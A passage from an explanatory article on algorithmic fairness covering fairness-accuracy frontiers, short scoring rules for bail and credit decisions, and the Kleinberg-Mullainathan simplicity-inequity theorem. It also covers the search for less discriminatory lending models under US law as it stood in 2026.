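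Auerbach and colleagues applied the test to the hospital's algorithm and concluded that some linear rule would be fairer, and more accurate for both Black and White patients. They found that large gains in fairness were possible without losing accuracy, but could not establish that large gains in accuracy were possible without losing fairness. This may be because they used a simple search method, which would not necessarily find an improvement even with unlimited data.

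Their result is consistent with the frontier for the same hospital, where narrowing the gap meant more mistakes for both groups. That trade-off applies only to rules already on the frontier, and the hospital's algorithm was not on it because it aimed to predict cost. As with the judges in New York, the poor starting point left room to improve both fairness and accuracy.

### Estimating the whole frontier

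Testing one algorithm is not enough to show how far it is from the fairest possible rule, or whether using group identity would help. The analyst needs to estimate the frontier itself. Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, do this using the fact that the feasible set has no dents. Such a shape is completely described by the straight lines that touch its edge without cutting through it. The support function gives the position of the line for each direction.

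Each line is simple to find. The analyst chooses a weight for each group's error and looks for the rule with the lowest weighted sum. To find that rule, the analyst can take each type of record separately and choose the decision that adds less to the sum. Putting all the weight on one group's error gives the best point for that group. The analyst uses negative weights to trace the part of the frontier where a higher error for A narrows the gap.

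In the invented hospital, if B's errors have a weight of 8 and A's a weight of −3, no rule can bring the weighted sum below 189. An existing rule that makes 25 errors in A and 33 in B reaches that minimum, since 8 × 33 − 3 × 25 = 189. A rule that dominated it would have to reduce B's errors by at least as much as A's, or the gap would grow. That would push the sum below 189, so no rule can dominate it. If the existing rule instead made 25 errors in A and 38 in B, no choice of weights could rule out a dominating rule, because B's best rule, with 17 errors in A and 30 in B, would dominate it.

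With real data, the analyst must estimate how likely each type of patient is to be in need, and errors in those estimates shift the lines. The 2025 version of Liu and Molinari's paper uses debiased machine learning, which corrects for these errors much as the doubly robust estimator did in the job training example. They provide tests of whether leaving out group identity is optimal and whether a less discriminatory alternative exists, and a way to estimate how far an algorithm is from the fairest point on the frontier. They also reexamined algorithms used in hospital care management and found alternatives on the frontier that were both fairer and more accurate.

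Auerbach and colleagues note two limits of this approach. It uses the same measure for accuracy and fairness, and it describes the frontier for all possible rules, so it cannot cap the number of people selected. The second limit is a drawback for a program that automatically enrolls only 3% of patients, because a rule on the unrestricted frontier might enroll far more. Investigators who need such a cap are better off with the sample-splitting test. Both methods also require data on how sick every patient turned out to be, enrolled or not. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* deals with records in which some outcomes are missing.

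With limited data, a designer cannot reach the frontier even with a perfect estimation method. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* studies how close a designer can get when one model must make forecasts for several groups, and derives methods that minimise the worst possible shortfall.

The shortfall can be unequal across groups when accuracy is measured by squared error. Suppose a model predicts a patient's need by multiplying a single input by an estimated slope. The error in each forecast due to a misestimated slope is the slope's error times the patient's input. A sampling variance of 0.01 in the slope therefore adds 0.01 times a group's average squared input to its expected squared error. If that average is 1 in group A and 4 in group B, the added error is 0.01 for A and 0.04 for B. When B already has the higher error, limited data widens the gap by 0.03, although the designer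 did nothing to favor A. Four times as much data would reduce the extra gap to 0.0075.

The best method in that paper depends on whether the designer knows how the inputs are distributed. A hospital often has a good idea of this distribution, because it has records for many more patients than it has followed for a year.

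## Checklists and short scores: what a simple rule gains and loses

Limited data is also a reason to keep a rule short, because each additional input has a weight that the designer may estimate badly. The other main reasons are that a judge or nurse can use a short checklist without a computer, an auditor can read all of it, and a person who gets a bad decision can see which fact to dispute.

These reasons call for different kinds of simplicity. An emergency room may most need a rule that requires few tests. A judge working without a computer also needs easy arithmetic. An auditor has to read the whole rule, whereas somebody disputing a decision needs only the part that applied to them. A decision tree, which sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions, can therefore be easy to contest but hard to audit. A tree with 1,000 endpoints may need only about ten questions to sort each person,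 but an auditor has to check every endpoint.

### Caps, prices and whole-number points

Some judges already use short scores. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) describes the Public Safety Assessment, which helps them decide whom to release before trial. The assessment gives whole-number weights to nine risk factors and produces separate scores for the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A grid then turns the scores into a recommendation, such as whether to require cash bail.

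To keep a rule short, a designer can cap the number of inputs or the number of successive questions in a tree. They can also penalize each input, or each endpoint of a tree, as in the three-part objective of the first section. A cap implies a penalty, just as a fairness constraint does. If a sixth input would have raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, a designer who stops at five is acting as if the penalty for an input is at least that large. Small whole-number weights make the arithmetic easier but don't shorten the list, so a rule with 30 inputs worth one point each is still long.

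Inputs and endpoints are different units, so neither count can compare a checklist with a tree. In *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2022) propose a common measure, decision complexity, which is the minimum number of parameters a model needs to make a prediction. They also judge how easily a person could work through each model. The table shows both for models that predict reoffending from the COMPAS records.

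| Model | Decision complexity | How easily a person could work through it |
|---|---|---|
| Tree with two levels of questions | 7 | high |
| Tree with three levels of questions | 15 | high |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of inputs, converted to a probability) | 6 | medium-high |
| Tree grown with almost no limit on size | 779 | medium |
| Neural network | 700 | low |
| Random forest (the combined predictions of 100 trees) | 59,126 | low |

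The two columns don't always match. The neural network has fewer parameters than the large tree, but only the tree has paths a person can follow. Decision complexity is therefore more useful for distinguishing a checklist from a random forest than for ranking models of similar size.

### A release rule that fits in a judge's head

Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2020), in *Simple rules to guide expert classifications*, give a recipe for building short scores that needs only standard software. They call it select, regress and round:

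1. Select up to *k* inputs, adding at each step the one that most improves the fit.
2. Fit a logistic regression to those inputs alone.
3. Rescale the weights so that the largest is *M* points, and round each one to the nearest whole number.

An input with fitted weight *β*ⱼ gets round(*M* *β*ⱼ / max |*β*|) points. In a rule for German credit records with *M* = 3, the largest weight was 1.56, which became 3 points. A weight of 0.92 became 2 points, and a weight of 0.1 became 0 points, so that input dropped out of the rule.

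Their main test uses about 165,000 cases of non-violent offenses from a large US city between 2010 and 2015. Judges released 69% of these defendants without bail. With five inputs, the recipe's score gave 3 points for unstable housing, the same as for two missed court dates. It also added or subtracted points depending on the type of defense attorney. Jung and colleagues warned that the housing item might be statistically accurate but still harm poorer defendants. After talking to experts in the prosecutor's office, they kept only two inputs.

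| Age | Points | Earlier failures to appear in court | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | 3 | none | 0 |
| 21 to 30 | 2 | one | 2 |
| 31 to 50 | 1 | two or more | 3 |
| 51 or over | 0 | | |

The rule releases anyone with 3 points or fewer, so a 19-year-old with a clean record goes free, while a 25-year-old who has missed one court date has to post bail. Of the defendants with exactly 3 points whom judges released, about 20% missed court.

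Under this rule, an estimated 79% of defendants would be released without bail, and 13.0% of all defendants would miss court, compared with 13.3% under the judges. A third fewer people would face bail than under the judges. At any given release rate, the two-input rule did almost exactly as well as a random forest and about as well as a logistic regression, each using all 64 available inputs.

Some outcomes are missing here, as in New York, and the researchers filled them in with a model's predictions. To check the result, they assumed a hidden trait that doubles a defendant's odds of release and can double or halve the odds of missing court. The estimated rate of missed court dates for a given rule then typically varied by half a percentage point, or by about one point if the trait tripled the odds instead. Both ranges are larger than the drop from 13.3% to 13.0%, so the firmer finding is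 that the court could release ten more people in every hundred with about the same rate of missed dates.

The judges left a lot of room for improvement. Some released more than 90% of defendants and others only 50%, and young defendants who had missed two or more court dates went free about as often as older defendants who had missed one. Jung and colleagues describe the rule as more equitable than the judges, partly because it treats people with the same record alike. This kind of fairness is separate from the gaps between groups discussed in earlier sections. The rule is harder on the young, since it releases a 55-year-old however many court dates they have missed but not a 20-year-old who has missed one. But anyone can see this from the table and object to it, which would be much harder with a 64-input model.

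### How much accuracy a short score loses

Short rules may do unusually well on the court records, because age and past behavior predict so much. Jung and colleagues therefore tried the recipe on 21 public datasets, on subjects from heart disease to poisonous mushrooms. They measured AUC, the chance that a random case with the outcome gets a higher score than a random case without it. Scores with up to five inputs and weights between −3 and 3 had an average AUC of 87%. Logistic regression did about equally well using every input, 20 on average. Random forests reached 92%, so the short scores put about 13 pairs in 100 in the wrong order and the forests about 8.

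Rounding lowered AUC by less than one percentage point. The researchers also compared their recipe with SLIM, a method that searches directly for the best whole-number weights. SLIM found a provably best answer within six hours for only seven of the 21 datasets. On average, both methods were right 86% of the time.

To explain why short scores do so well, Jung and colleagues treat simplification as random noise added to the score of a full logistic regression. If the full scores follow a bell curve of equal width among people with and without the outcome, then

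AUC(short) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC(full)) / √(1 + *γ*)).

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve, and *γ* is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the full scores among people with the same outcome. If the full model has an AUC of 90% and *γ* is 0.5, the short score has an AUC of 85%. The average *γ* across the 21 datasets was 0.22, which would give about 88%.

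The formula compares the short score only with a full logistic regression, so it leaves out whatever a weighted sum of any length would miss. In one dataset, the task was to tell whether White can win a chess endgame. The answer depends on how the pieces stand in relation to each other, and all the weighted sums did poorly. The formula also treats the lost information as noise that affects everyone alike, which is wrong if one group does worse on the omitted input.

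### Short trees that must also be fair

Jo and colleagues measured how much accuracy a short rule loses when it must also treat groups similarly. They looked for the most accurate decision tree that has one, two or three levels of questions and keeps the gap between groups within a limit *δ*. Common methods grow a tree one question at a time and can miss a better combination, so Jo and colleagues used a program that finds all the questions and final labels together.

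In the program, each person in the data is a unit that flows from the top of the tree to one of the final labels, along the branches that match their record. The share of a group that gets a given label is then a simple sum of the program's variables, and two linear inequalities, gap ≤ *δ* and −gap ≤ *δ*, express the fairness limit. The same approach works for selection rates, for error rates, and for selection rates among people with similar criminal records. However, the program is slow. It often failed to finish the three-level trees in three hours, which is probably why they did little better than smaller ones.

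The researchers used the COMPAS records, census income data and German credit records. They compared their trees with more complex models, such as neural networks and random forests, after applying standard methods for reducing group gaps. Where both could achieve the same gap, the best complex model was right 4.2 percentage points more often on average. In the credit data, for example, a random forest beat two-level trees by about six points.

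That average covers only the gaps that both kinds of model reached, and the trees also reached much smaller ones. On the COMPAS data, their gaps started at zero, while the neural network's were all at least 0.15. This advantage seems to come from the fairness constraint rather than the trees' short length. The program rejects any tree whose gap in the training data is above *δ*, whereas the other methods adjust a setting and accept whatever gap results. A complex model with an equally strict limit might do as well or better.

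A useless rule can also easily have a tiny gap. The trees for the COMPAS data were right between 55% and 68% of the time. Somewhat under half of those defendants reoffended, so a rule that labels everybody low risk would be right about 55% of the time and have no gap. Some of the fairest trees may have been predicting very little.

*SoK* (2023), a review of research on fairness, interpretability and privacy, notes that requiring a model to be interpretable can only shrink the set of models to choose from. It reports that in practice the trade-off between interpretability and fairness is complex and depends on the data. It also warns that correcting a model's outputs afterwards can make the model less simple. For example, a court could publish a seven-node tree, but if it then changed some of the tree's decisions at random to equalize error rates, defendants could no longer work out their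 own results.

### When many models are almost equally good

Requiring simplicity may not reduce accuracy if many different models are nearly equally accurate. Researchers call the models within a chosen tolerance of the best one the Rashomon set. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues from such sets that accuracy and simplicity need not conflict. Its example comes from Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac. A colleague had built a neural network with 2,000 weights. Working with the same data, Hoadley found that all the models with between 27 and 36 inputs performed equally well on test data, and that making them more complex did not help.

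This is good evidence against the 2,000 weights, but 27 inputs are still too many for a person to add up in their head. Hoadley's finding doesn't show that five would have been enough.

Having a choice among equally accurate models is also useful for fairness, and lenders are particularly interested in it. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) gives a method that lists small trees in order, starting with the most accurate. An analyst can go down the list until they find a tree that is fair enough or that leaves out an input people object to.

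A stricter limit on a rule's length leaves fewer rules to choose from. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) held the permitted loss of accuracy fixed and found that a tighter size limit narrowed the range of fairness that models could achieve. The range was wider for decision diagrams, which are more flexible than point scores. Every Rashomon set of decision diagrams included some models that favored women and some that favored men. But people find decision diagrams harder to understand, because their questions can combine several inputs. A designer who chooses a short score may therefore give up some fairness even if the score is no less accurate.

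### Why a simplified score can always be beaten

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that this loss is unavoidable under certain conditions. They imagine a college or employer that ranks applicants and accepts them from the top down. An applicant's true quality depends on their features and not on their group, so two people with the same features are equally good. One group is disadvantaged in that its share of applicants falls as quality rises.

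A simplified score divides applicants into classes and gives everyone in a class that class's average quality as their score. The score is simple if each class fixes some features and leaves the rest open, as in "strong test, any essay". This definition includes decision trees and rules that drop inputs. At least one class must combine people of different quality, since otherwise the score would lose no accuracy.

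The researchers judge a score by efficiency, which is the average quality of the people admitted, and by equity, which is the disadvantaged group's share of them. One score strictly improves on another if it is at least as good on both measures for every number of places, and better on both for some number of places. Their first theorem is that every simple score can be strictly improved.

Suppose a college stops reading essays. Among applicants with strong test results, those with a strong essay have a quality of 0.9 and those with a weak essay have a quality of 0.5. The advantaged group has 60 applicants with strong essays and 20 with weak ones, and the disadvantaged group has 20 of each. Without the essays, the college can't tell these 120 applicants apart, so it fills 60 places at random.

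| How the college fills 60 places | Average quality | Disadvantaged share |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore essays | 0.77 | 33% |
| Admit the disadvantaged group's strong essayists first, then ignore essays | 0.79 | 47% |
| Put the advantaged group's weak essayists last, otherwise ignore essays | 0.82 | 40% |
| Rank everyone by essay | 0.90 | 25% |

In the second row, 20 places go to disadvantaged applicants with a quality of 0.9. The other 40 are assigned at random among the remaining 100 applicants, whose average quality is 0.74 and of whom a fifth are disadvantaged. In total, 28 disadvantaged students get places, and both measures rise. The same change would help for any number of places below 120.

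The second and third rows show the two basic moves in the proof. If a class contains both groups, the college can usually take out some of the best disadvantaged applicants and rank them higher, or some of the worst advantaged applicants and rank them lower. In the proof, the college moves only a small fraction of them, chosen at random if necessary, so that the rest of the class keeps its place in the ranking.

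The hard case is a score that never puts the two groups in the same class. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that some advantaged applicant must then have a higher score than a disadvantaged applicant with an identical record. If both deserve at least the higher score, the college should move the disadvantaged applicant up. If both deserve no more than the lower score, it should move the advantaged applicant down. If they deserve a score in between, it can put a few such applicants from each group in a new class of their own.

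### More detail is not always fairer

The last row of the table has the most accurate ranking and the smallest disadvantaged share. A college that responded to the theorem by just reading every essay would raise quality and admit fewer disadvantaged students. With 60 places, it could bring the share back to 33% by favoring disadvantaged applicants only among equally good ones. But with 80 places, it would admit exactly the 80 strong essayists, of whom 25% are disadvantaged, compared with 33% if it ignored essays.

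Both of the improved rules use group membership. In this example, a rule that ignored it could not raise both measures. It would have to admit more strong essayists and fewer weak ones to raise quality, but half of the weak essayists are disadvantaged, compared with a quarter of the strong ones.

With more kinds of applicant, a rule that ignores group membership can sometimes raise both average quality and the disadvantaged share, though the rule may be odd. Suppose there are 100 strong essays worth 0.9 each, 100 middling ones worth 0.8 and 100 weak ones worth 0.5, and that disadvantaged applicants wrote 20%, 50% and 60% of them respectively. Ignoring essays gives an average quality of 0.73 and a disadvantaged share of 43%. If there are 100 places, admitting the middling essayists first and treating everyone else alike gives 0.80 and 50%. Few colleges would want to explain to a rejected applicant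 with a strong essay that a middling one would have improved their chances.

A law that forbids using the group may therefore rule out the improvement in the theorem. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that institutions may and do consider many forms of disadvantage, such as living in a poor area or having attended a poorly funded school. They also think lawmakers should know what is lost under a ban. These points are reasonable, but a US college that wants to offset a racial disadvantage could not adopt the second rule in the table.

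### How leaving out information creates a reason to use group membership

The second theorem concerns scores that ignore group membership. If such a score combines people of different quality, adding group membership always makes it more efficient and less equitable.

If the college reads the essays, it learns nothing more about an applicant's quality from their group, but once it stops reading them, it can use group membership to help predict what they would have shown. Average quality is 0.80 in the advantaged group and 0.70 in the disadvantaged group. A college that cares only about quality would then give all 60 places to advantaged applicants, which raises the average quality of admitted students from 0.77 to 0.80 and cuts the disadvantaged share from 33% to zero. Even disadvantaged applicants with excellent essays would be rejected, because the college wouldn't read them.

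Kleinberg and Mullainathan connect this to Agan and Starr's large field experiment on hiring. When local governments barred employers from asking about criminal records, racial gaps in callbacks grew significantly. One explanation is that employers who could no longer ask about records used race to guess who had one.

A tight cap on inputs can even make group membership the most useful input. Suppose applicants succeed if they have at least two of three qualifications. Members of the advantaged group have a 90% chance of having each qualification, and members of the disadvantaged group have a 10% chance. The groups are equally large, and the college has places for half of the applicants. Its rule may use only one fact about each applicant. If it selects by one qualification, 91% of those admitted succeed. If it selects by group, 97% do, although group membership has no effect on success once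 the qualifications are known. A designer who lets software pick the best few inputs should therefore check what it picks, as Jung and colleagues did with unstable housing.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem's definition of simplicity excludes a score that predicts quality directly with a weighted sum, because such a sum can give every applicant a different value and these values need not equal the true averages. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave that case open. But a more general version of the theorem covers any way of sorting applicants into classes that ignores group membership, however complicated. It covers the judges' two-input score if the court treats defendants with the same total as one class and uses their average risk. It also covers a tree with 1,000 endpoints if any endpoint combines people of different quality. The theorem is therefore a weak argument for choosing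 the long tree over the short score, since both can be beaten.

The conditions are also demanding. The disadvantaged group's share must fall at every step up in quality, and a lower average quality is not enough. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example in which the disadvantaged group has the lower average, 0.174 against 0.182, but more of the very best applicants. In that example, dropping one of the two features leaves a score that cannot be strictly improved, and adding group membership helps the disadvantaged group. The theorem also assumes that the recorded features completely determine quality. Real records rarely do, so even a model that uses every available input may create some incentive to use group membership.

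The theorem also doesn't show how large the loss is. It excludes inputs that make no difference at all, because dropping those is not a real simplification. But in Hoadley's credit data and in the court records, many inputs made almost no difference, and a score without them might be improvable only by a tiny amount. The calculation also assumes that true quality is known. A college with 20 applicants of one kind in its records could only roughly estimate how good they are, and it might move the wrong people up.

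The largest omission is what people gain from understanding a rule. Kleinberg and Mullainathan accept that a simple rule may be easier to check for bias and may let more people help design it, but they include neither benefit in their measures of efficiency and equity. If publishing a short score leads someone to notice and remove an unfair input, the disadvantaged group could gain more than it lost through simplification. Evidence on this has to come from rules in use, such as the explainable model that Amsterdam tried for welfare fraud checks. Jung and colleagues cite earlier studies showing that judges do not always follow even a clear score consistently.

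Groups can also differ in how often they get decisions they can understand. Some systems use a simple rule for the cases it handles well and a complex model for the rest. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) tested such hybrids and found that, in nearly every setting, some groups got decisions from the simple rule more often than others. With one method applied to the COMPAS data, Black defendants were generally less likely than other groups to get a decision they could understand.

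## Consumer credit: searching for an equally accurate, less discriminatory model

A lender may have many equally accurate models to choose from, and US law has given it a reason to compare their effects on different groups. Lending laws forbid disparate treatment, which means treating applicants differently because of race, sex or another protected trait. Courts and regulators have also recognized claims of disparate impact, which concern a policy's unequal effects on protected groups, whatever the lender intended.

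### The three steps of a case

A disparate-impact case usually goes as follows:

1. The person suing shows that a policy has a disproportionate effect on a protected group, for example that a credit model approves fewer women than men.
2. The lender shows that the policy serves a legitimate business need.
3. The person suing can still win by showing that another policy would meet the same need with a smaller disparity. Lawyers call this a less discriminatory alternative.

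An accurate credit model will usually pass the second step. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) reports that lawyers widely accept predicting who will repay as a business necessity. The case then depends on the third step. In the past, a proposed alternative might have changed a single input. For example, a lender that looks at gross income underrates elderly applicants whose income is partly tax-free, and it can correct for this. With a statistical model, the alternatives include every other way of weighting and combining the inputs, so someone has to search them. Courts have given little guidance on how to search, because few cases reach the third step and regulators usually settle before it.

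### The law in December 2026

The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under employment law in 1971 and under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, in 2015. It has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers all kinds of credit, allows them. From 1977 onward, federal regulations cited congressional committee reports as evidence that Congress had intended an "effects test" for credit.

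The federal government has abandoned that position. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". A year later the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes most of the rules under the credit act, deleted the effects test and said the act does not recognize it. In its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB argues that the act bans discrimination "on the basis of" certain traits and, unlike the employment and housing laws, contains no language about effects. Opponents replied that the act's text, the committee reports and decades of regulation all support the test. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, an official summary, lists two other changes. Lenders may no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special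 credit programs, and the ban on discouraging applicants now focuses on statements of intent to discriminate.

The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, but courts ultimately decide what the act means. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), thought it unclear whether courts would agree with the CFPB. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged the rule in federal court on October 29 (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). This was the second such lawsuit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

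The CFPB's rule does not change the Fair Housing Act, so mortgage applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under the 2015 decision. But they can expect less help from federal agencies. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

States can also impose their own requirements, so a national lender may still need to look for alternatives even if the CFPB never asks whether it did. New Jersey has a new disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

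### The smallest gap among good models

The third step can be written as an optimization problem:

minimize gap(*f*) over all models *f* with loss(*f*) ≤ (1 + *ε*) × *L*.

Loss is a model's average prediction error, *L* is the lowest loss that any model of the chosen type achieves, and *ε* is the tolerance. The models that meet the condition form the set of good models, also called the Rashomon set. Here the lender limits the loss and then makes the gap as small as it can, whereas a fairness constraint like the one in Broward County fixes the gap and allows whatever loss results.

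Suppose a lender has four models.

| Model | Loss | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.100 | 12 points |
| B | 0.101 | 7 points |
| C | 0.102 | 6 points |
| D | 0.108 | 1 point |

With no tolerance the lender must use A, with a tolerance of 1% it picks B, and with 2% it picks C. Each tolerance implies a range of weights, λ, on the gap. A lender that minimized loss plus λ times the gap would choose B for any λ between 0.02 and 0.10, but C only for λ between 0.10 and 0.12. Almost anyone who cares about the gap would accept the move from A to B, but the move from B to C loses as much accuracy and narrows the gap by only one point. A lender that reports only its tolerance doesn't reveal this difference.

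Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, developed a method for this search. It fits a model with a penalty on excess loss and adjusts the penalty until the loss is within the limit. Searching for the largest disparity as well as the smallest gives the full range among good models. When they applied the method to the COMPAS records, they found models with losses within 1% of COMPAS's own but much smaller racial differences in predicted risk, so a company defending COMPAS could not say that its accuracy required the disparity.

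They also studied personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. They wanted to predict default while narrowing the difference in average predicted risk between applicants from disadvantaged regions and other applicants. Fewer than half of the applications led to a loan, so the records have selective labels. As in the New York bail study, they estimated the missing outcomes from people with similar records, here by fitting a model of default to the funded loans.

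To check the results against outcomes for everyone, the researchers simulated funding decisions and defaults using models fitted to the real data. They hid the simulated outcomes of unfunded applicants from the search. With the missing outcomes filled in, the search narrowed the regional gap with little or no loss of accuracy. When the researchers evaluated models only on funded applicants, every model's gap looked smaller than it was. A lender that audits only its own borrowers could therefore miss much of a disparity. However, the simulation guarantees that funded and unfunded applicants with the same features have the same risk of default, so it does not test how well the method works when loan officers know something that the records omit.

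### Finding the fairest linear model, or proving there is none

Coston and colleagues' method produces a collection of models and picks one at random for each application. Gillis and colleagues object that a rejected applicant could keep applying until a more favorable model came up. A lender could prevent this by randomly assigning each person one model in advance, but two applicants with identical records could still get different decisions. Gillis and colleagues therefore look for a single model.

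Gillis and colleagues also define equal performance more strictly, requiring an alternative to do at least as well as the original on each kind of mistake separately. Suppose two models each make 100 mistakes among 1,000 applicants. The first refuses 60 people who would have repaid and approves 40 who default, while the second refuses 40 and approves 60. Both are 90% accurate, but if a default costs ten times what a repaid loan earns, the first model's mistakes cost 60 + 400 = 460 units and the second's cost 40 + 600 = 640. The second model would not qualify as an alternative to the first because it approves more people who default.

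This protects the lender, but it also excludes some models that would make more money. A third model that refused 80 good applicants and approved 35 bad ones would cost 430 units, less than the first model. It would still fail the test because it refused more people who would have repaid.

The search covers linear models, which base decisions on a weighted sum of the inputs. Each applicant in the data has a variable equal to 1 if the model is wrong about them and 0 if it is right. Group error rates are then sums of these variables, and the solver looks for the weights that give the smallest gap between groups without raising either kind of error. It divides the possible solutions into branches and discards any branch it can prove has nothing better than the best model found so far.

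As it runs, the solver also tracks the lowest gap that might still be possible. If it has found a model with a gap of 3 points and proved that no linear model can get below 2, the gap can shrink by at most one more point. When the two numbers are equal, the solver has proved that its model is the best. Faster methods replace the count of mistakes with a smooth approximation. The approximation may cause them to miss a fairer model, so failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

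Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits, using three datasets, two types of original model and three sets of lending conditions. They fitted each original model to 60% of the data, searched for an alternative on another 20%, and kept the last 20% for a final check. The table shows the search results for three audits in which the original model was a logistic regression under standard lending conditions. The gap is the difference between two groups in the false negative rate, which for a lender is the share of creditworthy applicants it refuses. The groups are men and women in the German credit and income data, and people with and without much credit history in the FICO data.

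| Data | Gap, original and alternative | False negative rate, original and alternative | False positive rate, original and alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit records | 13.9%, 3.3% | 52.3%, 50.9% | 9.6%, 8.6% |
| German credit records | 12.3%, 0.0% | 36.2%, 0.0% | 30.5%, 28.8% |
| Census income | 0.9%, 0.0% | 84.0%, 81.8% | 1.2%, 1.1% |

The search found a fairer linear model in all 18 audits and proved it the best possible in 14. In the FICO audit shown here, it ran out of time after an hour without a proof, but reducing the gap from 13.9% to 3.3% would still be useful evidence in a lawsuit. Other gains were tiny. In one audit of the income data, the gap fell from 0.9% to 0.8%, which a court might reasonably ignore.

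On the German data, the alternative wrongly refuses nobody and approves fewer defaulters than the original. This looks too good, because the search had only about 200 people and 56 inputs to work with and could tailor the weights to those individuals. The final 20% of the data gives a more reliable comparison, and the gains remained there in 15 of the 18 audits.

A proof that no better model exists is also limited to linear models, the recorded inputs and the people in the data. When the original model was a random forest, Gillis and colleagues let the alternative's error rates rise by half a percentage point. They concluded that, without this allowance, no linear model was an alternative to the forest on the German data. Someone suing the lender could still propose a different forest.

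### Gains that disappear on new data

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) gives an extreme example of this problem. Suppose a court measures accuracy on the lender's old records, which show who repaid, and disparity on more recent applicants. A rule that approves exactly the past borrowers who repaid, and every recent applicant, is perfectly accurate on the first dataset and has no disparity on the second, but it would bankrupt the lender. No court would accept this rule, but Laufer and colleagues point out that no sharp line separates it from a flexible model that has memorized its training data.

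Engineers normally deal with this by testing a model on data not used to build it. In court, there may be no such data left, because the person suing could have used all the records to find the alternative. Laufer and colleagues therefore want courts to ask how a model can reasonably be expected to perform in future. They require an alternative to have expected accuracy at least as high as the original's and a significantly smaller expected disparity. If the lender chose a simple model because it had little data, a court should be suspicious of a complex neural network that beats the simple model on the same records. The sample-splitting test from the hospital example can help if somebody sets aside part of the data before the search begins.

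Data collected after a model's launch raise another difficulty. Suppose a lender finds two models that look equally accurate and fair, and picks one. A year later, new applications show that the other would have had a smaller disparity. If the court uses the new data, the lender loses for failing to predict something it could not have known. If the court ignores the new data, the lender may keep using the worse model. Laufer and colleagues think that data from before launch are the right basis for judging the lender's past conduct, and that all the data are better for deciding what it should do next. But a disparate-impact case uses the same alternative model for both purposes, and they leave that conflict to the courts.

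Even a careful search will leave the lender open to such hindsight. Laufer and colleagues retrained a random forest on up to 100 random resamples of census income data and kept the version with the smallest gap on a separate evaluation set. Training more versions reduced the kept version's average gap on new data without making it less useful. But it also lowered the chance that the kept version had the smallest gap of all on new data, because there were more versions to choose from. Someone who later tested all the rejected versions would probably find a fairer one.

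### Is the search too hard?

A lender might argue that a disparity in approvals is unavoidable when groups repay at different rates. Laufer and colleagues calculate when this is true. A model's usefulness can be measured as the share of good applicants (those who would repay) it approves minus the share of bad applicants it approves, so a perfect model scores 1. Suppose two groups have 500 applicants each, and 450 would repay in the first group and 400 in the second. A perfect model approves those 850 people and no one else. To equalize approvals with the smallest loss of usefulness, the lender refuses 50 good applicants in the first group. It then approves 800 of the 850 good applicants and no bad ones, for a score of 0.94.

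A lender whose model scores 0.94 or less therefore can't claim that arithmetic alone rules out an equally useful model with no disparity. Real models score far below this limit. The original FICO model in the table scores 0.38 (47.7% of good applicants approved, minus 9.6% of bad ones). But the calculation assumes that the lender knows who will repay when choosing whom to approve. It therefore shows only that an alternative is mathematically possible, and a lender may not be able to build one from the information on an application form.

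A lender could also argue that finding the fairest model takes too much computation. Laufer and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, as finding the best ride policy can be. If the lender must treat applicants with the same record alike, it has to choose which records to approve, and approving each one changes profit and the approval gap by fixed amounts. Finding the best combination is like choosing numbers from a long list that add up to an exact target. But Laufer and colleagues also show that a lender that knows the population can efficiently get as close to the best answer as it likes. If the law counts an alternative only when it improves on the lender's model by some minimum amount, a near-optimal model is enough to protect the lender.

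### Should lenders have to search?

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* argues that lenders should have to search for less discriminatory models. Black and colleagues (2024) reason that a lender cannot call its model necessary if, with reasonable effort, it could have found an equally accurate one with a smaller disparity. They would move part of the third step into the second, so that a lender defending its model would have to show that it had looked for alternatives. Applicants are poorly placed to do this search because they have neither the model nor the data.

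In comments to the CFPB, one industry group replied that lenders already have every incentive to lend to all creditworthy borrowers. That is a good reason to expect lenders to look for more accurate models, but profit gives them no reason to prefer the fairer of two equally profitable ones. Black and colleagues claim that nearly every algorithm with a disparate impact has a less discriminatory alternative. The 18 audits support this claim if any reduction in disparity counts, but support it much less if the reduction has to be large and hold up on new data.

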